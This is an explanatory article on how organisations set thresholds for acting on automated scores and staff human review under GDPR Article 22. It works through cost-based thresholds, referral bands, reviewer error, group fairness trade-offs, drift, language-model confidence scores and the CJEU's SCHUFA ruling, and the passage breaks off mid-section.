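# Setting thresholds for acting on AI outputs and choosing the people who supervise them

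## Scores, thresholds and human reviewers in data protection law

Many organisations use software to give each person or transaction a score, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. They then treat those above a threshold, or cut-off, differently from those below it. The organisation has to choose the threshold and decide whether and when a person checks the result. In the European Union, both choices fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of information about identifiable people since May 2018. Article 22 restricts serious decisions about people made by software without meaningful human involvement.

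### From a score to a blocked account

Suppose a payment company scores every account for fraud. A customer who is moving house logs in from a new phone and sends a large deposit to a landlord she has never paid before. The company's model, built from records of past frauds, combines these facts into a score of 0.83. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the software blocks the account within a second and queues the case for review. An employee, the reviewer, opens the case the next morning, by which time the landlord may have let the flat to someone else. The reviewer either leaves the block in place or lifts it. Lifting it is an override, a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output.

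*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press explainer, describes the same chain, in which an organisation collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. The step from data to score is usually profiling, the GDPR's term for automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or behaviour. Profiling uses other people's histories. The customer scored 0.83 because accounts with a similar pattern often turned out to be fraudulent.

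Some automated decisions involve no profiling. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) give the example of speeding fines based only on camera evidence. Such a fine would involve profiling if the authority tracked the driver's habits over time and adjusted the amount accordingly. The Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them that May.

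### Four outcomes, the base rate and calibration

An account above the threshold is either a correct alert (the account was fraudulent) or a false alert (the customer was honest, like the one with the new landlord). An account below the threshold is either a missed case, which the system should have flagged, or a correct clearance. Suppose the company scores 100,000 accounts in a month and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. With invented but consistent figures, two possible thresholds compare like this:

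| Outcome | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 430 | 690 |
| False alerts | 70 | 210 |
| Missed cases | 570 | 310 |
| Correct clearances | 98,930 | 98,790 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches 260 more frauds and blocks 140 more honest customers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the company thinks a stolen balance is compared with a lost flat, a judgment that can't be derived from the model.

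The base rate is the share of true cases among everyone the system scores, here 1 in 100. When the base rate is this low, overall accuracy means very little. At a threshold of 0.8 the system classifies 99.4% of accounts correctly, but a company that blocked nobody would be correct for about 99% of them. False alerts and missed cases therefore need separate counts.

Scores are calibrated when, for example, about 80% of cases scored 0.8 turn out to be true cases. The scores in the table are assumed to be calibrated, so 86% of the 500 accounts above 0.8, which have an average score of 0.86, are fraudulent. Real systems can lose calibration. If fraudsters move to another company and the base rate of fraud halves, a model built on last year's records may keep giving the same high scores to accounts that are now mostly honest.

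Even a perfectly calibrated score describes a group. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of a surgery whose computer places a patient among those most likely to get heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never falls ill, because it only expressed a likelihood. Similarly, 0.83 may have been a sound score for the customer with the new landlord, since 17 in 100 accounts with that score belong to honest people, but blocking her was still a mistake. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, which in the Working Party's view covers both the score and the data used to produce it. People also have a right to add information that the system lacked.

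### Why the threshold is the controller's choice

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the example, the payment company decided to score accounts and what should happen to customers with high scores, so it is responsible for the threshold, even if a supplier delivered the software with 0.8 already filled in. The Article 29 Working Party treated a company that takes solely automated decisions with serious effects as the controller that has to comply with Article 22, even if the company bought the profile from a data broker. It left open whether the broker might have to comply too. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

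The GDPR gives the controller duties and no number. The duties that bear most directly on a threshold are these:

- **Accuracy.** The controller has to consider accuracy when it collects data, when it analyses them, when it builds a profile and when it applies the profile to someone. Correct raw data aren't enough if the dataset is unrepresentative.
- **Fairness.** Profiling must not lead to unjustified discrimination, for example by shutting some people out of credit, insurance or jobs.
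- **Risk assessment.** The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, before it bases decisions with serious effects on systematic and extensive profiling. In the Working Party's reading this duty also covers decisions that are only partly automated, so adding a reviewer doesn't remove it.

Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, comes closest to setting a standard. It calls for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and for measures that minimise the risk of errors. But each of the two thresholds in the table reduces one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and the recital gives no guidance on how to weigh them. The controller has to choose a threshold and be able to defend it. The impact assessment seems the obvious place to record the reasoning, since the Working Party already expected controllers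 to use it to document how far people take part in the decision and at what stage.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Rijo traces the idea behind Article 22 of the GDPR to a French data protection law of 1978, which limited the use of automated processing in court decisions. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 turned it into a more general right concerning automated individual decisions, which the GDPR kept, with explicit references to profiling.

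Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The right applies only when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or status. The Article 29 Working Party's examples include a cancelled contract, a refused housing benefit and a refusal of entry to a country. It conceded that "similarly significant" effects are hard to define precisely. A decision is more likely to qualify if it changes a person's circumstances or choices, has a lasting impact, or excludes people or discriminates against them. Decisions on credit, health services, jobs and university places could all qualify.

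Permanently closing the customer's account would end a contract, which is a legal effect. An overnight block is a harder case. Most customers would find it a nuisance, but it plausibly meets the test for someone who loses a flat because of it, and the company can't know in advance who that will be.

According to the Working Party, having an employee click "confirm" on every block isn't enough to stop the decisions from being "solely" automated. Human oversight must be meaningful and more than "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision remains solely automated. Article 22 doesn't apply if the system in effect makes a recommendation and a person weighs it with other factors before deciding.

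#### A prohibition or a right to object

The Working Party read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they take any action. This reading was controversial from the start. During the consultation on the draft guidelines, *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that they turned a simple right to opt out into a full ban and went well beyond the GDPR's own provisions.

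The word "right" supports the critics' reading. The Working Party relied on recital 71, which lists the cases in which such decisions "should be allowed" and so implies that they are not allowed in others. Regulators have continued to follow the Working Party's reading. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that automated processing of this kind is lawful only under one of the exceptions.

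If customers had only a right to opt out, the payment company could block every account scoring above 0.8, including those of customers who never learn that software made the decision, and wait for objections. Under a prohibition, the company needs an exception before it blocks anyone this way.

#### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The Working Party interpreted "necessary" narrowly: if an effective and less intrusive method exists, the exception fails. It accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones.
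- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a possible use.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The payment company would probably look to the contract exception first, but it's unclear whether it applies. Employees could examine five hundred alerts a month, which counts against the claim that automating the decision is necessary. On the other hand, a fraudster can empty an account in minutes, and a review the next morning would come too late to prevent the loss. The company can't rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud instead. In the Working Party's view, that interest can justify profiling in general but not a decision that meets the conditions of Article 22.

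If the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The company must also tell customers that it makes automated decisions, give them meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the likely consequences. Using sensitive data, such as health data, requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. If no exception applies, the company must drop the plan or involve people enough that the decision is no longer solely automated.

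#### The state of the law in December 2026

Article 22 still applies in its original wording, but the European Commission has proposed changes to it in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of changes to the article's structure from a compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate.

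The Council of the EU's explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a later compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but would make the contract exception easier to use. A decision could count as necessary even if a person could also have taken it. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint committee draft in the European Parliament in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions.

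The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). On 2 December the law firm Arthur Cox still described the changes as a proposal (*Horizon Scanner*, 2026).

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU rule. Rijo reports that since February 2026 it has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards and with an exception for sensitive data.

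### Three kinds of human review

If a person meaningfully reviews a case before the decision takes effect, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. The Article 29 Working Party contrasted a loan decision that a person makes based on a profile with one that an algorithm makes and the applicant receives without any prior human assessment.

The payment company's process resembles the second loan. Its software blocks the account at once, so the overnight block is a solely automated decision even if an employee reviews it carefully the next morning. A later decision to close the account could be the employee's own. The company could instead set two thresholds, blocking accounts automatically only above 0.95 and sending scores between 0.5 and 0.95, the referral band, to an employee before anything happens to the customer. Customers above 0.95 would still face a solely automated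 block, and the company would need an exception if the effects were serious enough.

A review after a complaint is the human intervention that Article 22 guarantees when a controller relies on contract or consent. It can correct the outcome but doesn't change how the original decision was made. The reviewer again needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the customer adds. In the example, a tenancy agreement would probably settle the case quickly. But only people who complain get this review, and fraudsters whom the system missed have no reason to complain.

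Monitoring the whole system involves measuring rates instead of reviewing individual cases. The Working Party recommended frequent checks of the data for bias, audits of algorithms and regular reviews of accuracy. It said these should continue after launch and that the results should be used in the system's design. Monitoring can show that scores are no longer calibrated, or that one group of honest customers gets far more false alerts than another. The company can also estimate how many cases it misses, provided it follows up reports from fraud victims and investigates a sample of accounts below the threshold.

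Reviewers also need monitoring because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. One rough indicator is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. In the table, 70 of the 500 blocks at the 0.8 threshold were false alerts, so reviewers who judged every case correctly would lift 14% of the blocks. An override rate near zero would be a reason to suspect token review, but a rate of 14% would not prove that the reviewers judged correctly, since they might have lifted the wrong 70 blocks.

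## How a threshold is worked out, and how reviewer error changes it

The payment company blocked accounts that scored above 0.8. If its scores are calibrated, that threshold is right only for a company that considers blocking an honest customer four times as bad as missing a fraud. This follows from a short calculation based on how bad each error is. A company with reviewers also has to include their time and mistakes in the calculation, which can change the threshold a lot.

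### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a case is a true case, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alert and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed case. (The letters stand for "false positive" and "false negative", the statistical names for the two errors.) An organisation that acts on the case is wrong with probability $1-p$, so acting has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $p \times C_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when the first number is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

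$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a false alert has a cost of 9 and a missed case has a cost of 1, the threshold is 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so costs of 900 and 100 give the same result. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alert, it is 0.1.

Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money, and that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the paper's example, refusing an honest customer costs the bank 20 dollars in annoyance, refusing a fraudster is worth 20 dollars, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The bank should then refuse a 10-dollar payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, and a 1,000-dollar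 payment if it is above about 4%, so a single threshold would be wrong for most payments.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A bank that records a refused good borrower as a loss of 1 and an approved one as a gain of 1 has counted the same profit twice. If a default costs 5, this mistake lowers the repayment probability the bank requires to approve a loan from 83% to 71%.

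The rule needs calibrated scores. Suppose wrongly acting on a case costs 9 and missing a true case costs 1. If only 60% of the cases scored 0.9 are true, acting on them has an expected cost of 3.6 per case, compared with 0.6 for not acting. Some models rank cases well but give scores that are too close to 0 or 1. For these, Elkan recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. Scores don't have to be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) notes that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An organisation should therefore check calibration most carefully near the threshold.

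Data can't determine how bad each kind of error is. For predictions of reoffending, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a missed case is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alert. Under the cost rule, a ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of 0.28 and a ratio of 15 gives 0.06. Someone also has to decide whose losses count. If the payment company counts the stolen balances it has to cover but not a customer's loss of a flat, it will choose a threshold that is too low for its customers.

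### Two thresholds and an imperfect reviewer

In this invented example, a benefits office scores 10,000 files for undeclared income, and 200 of them are true cases. At threshold A, the system flags 80% of the true cases and 5% of the other files. At the higher threshold B, it flags 60% and 1%. A caseworker spends 15 minutes on each flagged file, correctly clears 70% of the false alerts and wrongly clears 10% of the flagged true cases.

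| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 160 | 120 |
| False alerts | 490 | 98 |
| Hours of review | 162.5 | 54.5 |
| Correct alerts left after review | 144 | 108 |
| False alerts left after review | 147 | about 29 |
| True cases missed in total | 56 | 92 |

Even after the caseworker removes 343 false alerts under A, 147 remain, which is more than the 98 that B would produce with no reviewer.

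If a false alert costs 9 and a missed case costs 1, both thresholds are worse than leaving all 10,000 files alone, which would cost 200. Acting on every alert would cost 4,450 under A and 962 under B. Review reduces these costs to 1,379 and about 357, before counting the caseworker's time. Only 55% of the alerts under B are correct, and the cost rule requires 90%.

The choice between A and B depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alert. Without review, A finds 40 more true cases than B but produces 392 more false alerts, so A is better only if a missed case is more than 9.8 times as bad as a false alert. After review, the difference is 36 true cases and about 118 false alerts, so a missed case only has to be more than 3.3 times as bad. Leaving staff time aside, an office that considers a missed case five times as bad as a false alert should choose B if it acts on alerts directly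 and A if the caseworker checks them first.

A needs 108 more hours of staff time than B, or 3 hours for each additional true case. If the office picks A but pays for only the 54.5 hours that B requires, the caseworker has about 5 minutes per file, and there is little reason to expect the error rates measured at 15 minutes to hold. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data processing by EU institutions, lists sufficient time among the conditions for effective review and warns against treating reviewers as a safety net for an underperforming system.

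### The referral band

The limits of a referral band, the range of scores that goes to a reviewer, also follow from costs. The mathematics goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to answer. In the simplest version, each error costs 1 and declining costs $c$, where $c$ is less than 0.5. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the rule for two classes, which is to decline whenever $p$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, the referral band runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

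The band of scores that should go to review changes when the costs are unequal. Suppose a false alert costs 9, a missed case costs 1 and a review costs 0.2, and for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. A review then costs 0.2 whatever the score. Leaving the file alone has an expected cost of $p$, so review is better once $p$ is above 0.20. Acting without review has an expected cost of $9(1-p)$, which falls below 0.2 once $p$ is above about 0.98. A perfect reviewer should therefore get every file scored between 0.20 and 0.98.

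The caseworker in the benefits office leaves 30% of false alerts in place and wrongly clears 10% of true cases. The expected cost of sending her a file is the cost of her time plus the cost of both kinds of mistake:

$$0.2 + 0.3 \times 9(1-p) + 0.1 \times p = 2.9 - 2.6p$$

This is less than $p$, the cost of leaving the file alone, when $p$ is above $2.9/3.6$, or about 0.81. It is less than $9(1-p)$, the cost of acting at once, when $p$ is below $6.1/6.4$, or about 0.95. So she should only get files scored between about 0.81 and 0.95. Expected costs at a few scores make the comparison easier to see:

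| Score | Leave alone | Act at once | Perfect reviewer | Caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The band shrinks mostly at its lower end. At a score of 0.5, half the files belong to honest people, and the caseworker would let action go ahead against 30% of those people, at a cost of 9 each. The office does less harm by leaving the files at that score alone. At the highest scores, almost every file is a true case, so she has few false alerts to catch, and her time and the true cases she wrongly clears cost more than she saves. If she caught fewer than about 32% of false alerts, with the other figures unchanged, her review would not be worth having at any score.

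A review may still be legally required above 0.95. If stopping a benefit is a decision with legal effects and no exception in Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the office needs meaningful human involvement at 0.97 just as it does at 0.90. In this example, a review at 0.97 adds 0.11 to the expected cost per file, and the increase can't exceed 0.3 at any score. The office could reasonably accept that increase in order to comply, particularly since 3 in 100 people with a score of 0.97 have done nothing wrong.

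Any weakness in the scores also affects these bands. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes. The calculation also assumes that the caseworker is equally accurate at every score. Automation bias may well make her less accurate on files that the system scores highly. In a study that the EDPS describes, for example, radiologists became significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

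One response is to estimate the reviewers' errors case by case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trained one model to estimate the probability of fraud and another to predict which analyst would judge a given alert correctly. A third component assigned the alerts to minimise the total cost of errors without giving any analyst more work than they could handle. This reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. However, the nine analysts were simulated, and most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. The result shows that the method works if analysts' mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn, but it doesn't establish whether real analysts' mistakes do.

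A referral band can also miss the cases that most need a person. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguous cases, in which the model can't separate the classes, from novel ones, which look unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguous cases tend to get middling scores, but a novel case can get any score, including 0.99, because the model is extrapolating. Catching novel cases requires a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before or alongside the scoring. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits claim whose income records conflict with the declared income, and cautions that systems often have no mechanism for handing such cases to a person.

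### Different error rates for different groups

A threshold that is the same for everyone can still produce very different error rates. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, software that scores US criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the two findings are compatible, using an equation that holds for any system with a threshold:

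$$\text{false alert rate} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1-\text{miss rate})$$

Here $b$ is the group's base rate, and precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The false alert rate is the share of non-cases that the system flags, and the miss rate is the share of true cases that it does not flag. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision were 65% and the miss rate 35% in both groups, the false alert rate would be 36% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. Making the false alert rates equal would require unequal precision or unequal miss rates.

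Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without reference to any threshold. They asked for scores that are calibrated in each group, and for true cases to have the same average score in both groups, say $x$, and everyone else to have the same average score in both groups, say $y$. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

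$$b = bx + (1-b)y$$

This can be rewritten as $b(1-x) = (1-b)y$. One solution is $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise $b/(1-b)$ must equal $y/(1-x)$, which is the same number for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that flagging the same share of each group also conflicts with calibration and with equal error rates.

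An organisation could set a separate threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The group with the higher base rate has more false alerts and fewer missed cases at every shared threshold, and separate thresholds can equalise the error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar approach, which keeps the scores calibrated and equalises errors only at the decision stage. But two people from different groups with the same score, and so the same probability of being a true case, can then be treated differently. Under the cost rule, this means treating a false alert as worse for one of them than for the other. The organisation would also need to know everyone's group, which may be sensitive data.

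Precision can also be equalized, but how closely depends on how well the scores are calibrated. With the method in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), the difference in precision between two groups is at most twice the largest calibration error. If scores are off by up to 3 percentage points, precision could differ by up to 6 points.

Which measure to equalise depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false alert rates for a decision to detain someone. Amsterdam had to make this choice for Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the original version:

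| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53% | 35% |
| Flagged among those who did not need investigating | 44% | 26% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of all alerts | 33% | 40% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of all applicants | 18% | 14% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures and Dutch applicants on one. The figures imply base rates of about 60% and 47%, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. The city chose to equalise the last measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It retrained the model with different weights for applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. Most of the gap disappeared, but the difference between parents and other applicants grew.

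The base rates may also be unreliable. Amsterdam trained the model on past investigations, and caseworkers may have been quicker to judge a foreign applicant's file suspicious. If so, a score could be perfectly calibrated to the caseworkers' judgments and still overstate the probability that a foreign applicant had done something wrong.

### Drift after deployment

Drift is a change, after deployment, in the people a system scores or the behaviour it looks for. The simplest kind is a change in the base rate alone, for which Elkan derived an exact correction. It is easiest to state in odds, the probability of a true case divided by the probability of the opposite. If the base rate changes from $b$ to $b'$, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

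$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose the base rate of fraud at the payment company halves from 1% to 0.5%. An account scored 0.8 is then only about 67% likely to be fraudulent. The company would have to raise its threshold to about 0.89 to keep blocking only accounts that are at least 80% likely to be fraudulent.

A training set that doesn't resemble the real population causes the same problem from the first day. More than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data counted as worth investigating, but caseworkers had previously flagged only around 7% of the people on benefits. The city set the threshold at 0.56. If the two base rates were 50% and 7% and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. That threshold would suit a city that considers a missed case ten times as bad as a needless investigation.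 This is a rough illustration, because the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but Amsterdam is unlikely to have intended such a ratio, since the model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations.

The city tried the retrained model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The bias also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city gave up on the pilot that November.

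Lighthouse Reports thought that a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess false alerts, which fits the calculation above. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The city had last tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. The applicants may have changed since then, or the new weights may have fitted peculiarities of the older data. The fairness test that the model passed before launch did not predict how it would treat people a year later.

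### Confidence scores from language models

The models discussed so far normally produce a score, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text. Two common ways to get a score from it are to ask it how confident it is and to calculate one from the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word while writing its answer.

A model asked how confident it is will produce a number, but that number is generated text like the rest of its output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right. There is good evidence for this in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the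 time, whether or not they are correct. A threshold is useless on such scores, and recalibration doesn't fix this. It could replace "99% sure" with the real success rate, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if both come with the same number.

Larger models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 questions and rated their stated confidence using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is 90% sure and wrong gets 0.81 for that answer, and one that always says 50% gets 0.25. Two models beat the human tester, so the position paper's pessimism seems too general. But the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states a matching level of confidence. Newer models weren't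 always better calibrated than older ones.

A model can also rank cases well without being calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. This is useful for deciding which problems to try first, but it doesn't justify using the probabilities in the cost rule, because halving every one of them would leave the AUROC unchanged.

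Confidence computed from a model's probabilities has done better than stated confidence in some tests and worse in others. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does. It also cites research from 2023 in which stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. An organisation that wants to set a threshold on either kind of score would have to test it on its own cases with known outcomes, because exam questions and conjectures are poor substitutes for benefit files.

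### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to any model, including a badly calibrated one. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%.

Suppose the benefits office has 999 old files with known outcomes. For each file, it subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct answer from 1, so a larger number means a worse prediction. It sorts these numbers and finds the 900th smallest, say 0.7. For a new file, it keeps every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives "true case" a probability of 0.9, the office keeps only that answer. If the probability is 0.1, it keeps only "not a true case", and if it is 0.5, it keeps both and sends the file to a reviewer. The answers it keeps will include the correct one for at least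 90% of new files on average. This holds even with a worse model, though more files will be left undecided.

The 90% is an average over all files, so it can mislead when true cases are rare, just as overall accuracy can. Always answering "not a true case" would be right for 98% of the office's files but would miss every true case. The office can avoid this problem by calibrating separately on old files that were true cases and old files that weren't, so that the guarantee holds for each group. Even then, conformal prediction doesn't guarantee that any particular share of alerts is correct. Up to about 980 of the 9,800 honest files could have sets that leave out the correct answer, and these files could easily outnumber the true cases among the alerts.

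The guarantee also requires new files to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference, and drift violates this requirement. Choosing 90% instead of 99% is another judgment about consequences, which the office still has to make and defend.

### What a controller should record

A controller that has worked through the steps above should be able to record the following in its impact assessment:

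- the cost it assigned to a false alert and to a missed case, who decided this, and whose losses they counted
- the numbers of correct alerts, false alerts and missed cases at the chosen threshold and at a higher and a lower one
- the base rate in the training data and in the population that the system actually scores, and the date of the last calibration check
- the limits of the referral band, the error rates of the reviewers and how it measured them, and the minutes available per case
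- any range of scores in which review costs more than it saves but the law requires it anyway
- error rates for each relevant group, which of them it tried to equalise, and which gaps it accepted as a result
- for a language model, whether the confidence score is stated or computed, and how it performed on the controller's own cases
- what would lead it to change the threshold, for example a fall in the share of alerts that turn out to be correct.

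The EDPS recommends showing reviewers confidence scores so that they can judge how reliable an output is. A caseworker who sees "0.56" will probably read it as slightly more likely than not, so if the real probability is closer to 9%, she should see 9% instead.

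## Credit scoring and the SCHUFA ruling

In consumer credit, a credit agency often calculates the probability that an applicant will repay, and a lender sets the threshold that probability must reach. Unlike a high fraud score, a high credit score is good for the applicant, so the lender refuses people below the threshold. A false alert is then a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a missed case is an approved applicant who defaults.

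### Who refused the loan

A German lender refused a loan to a person known in court files as OQ, after an unfavourable report from SCHUFA, a credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain its assessment and to delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whom to lend to. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

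In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret the article. The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning, which can include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The effect on the applicant was harder to establish, because the bank refuses the loan, not SCHUFA. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases if the score is too low, and concluded that a score used in this way significantly affects the applicant.

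Under the ruling, an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, in wording the law firm Michalsons quotes. The lender's refusal doesn't have to follow automatically. According to the National Law Review's summary, it is enough that the score makes the person ineligible in practice and the lender then refuses.

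The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's calculation would be treated as preparation, and OQ could not invoke against SCHUFA the rights that apply to automated decisions. OQ could still ask the lender for an explanation, but a lender that buys a finished score generally can't explain it because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

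The ruling also settled whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right to object. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, the Court read it as a prohibition in principle. An agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions before it produces those scores.

The agency has no contract with the loan applicant, but that may not rule out the contract exception, since Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller" and the lender is one. The score would also have to be necessary for that contract. The possible basis for the national law exception was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which regulates the use of credit scores. The Wiesbaden court doubted that section 31 was compatible with the GDPR, and the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. According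 to Thomas Helbing's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, national law must not settle in advance how to balance the interests involved.

### Three ways to use a credit score

In Elkan's loan example, the lender requires an 83% probability of repayment. A lender can apply this threshold in several ways, and the SCHUFA ruling affects them differently.

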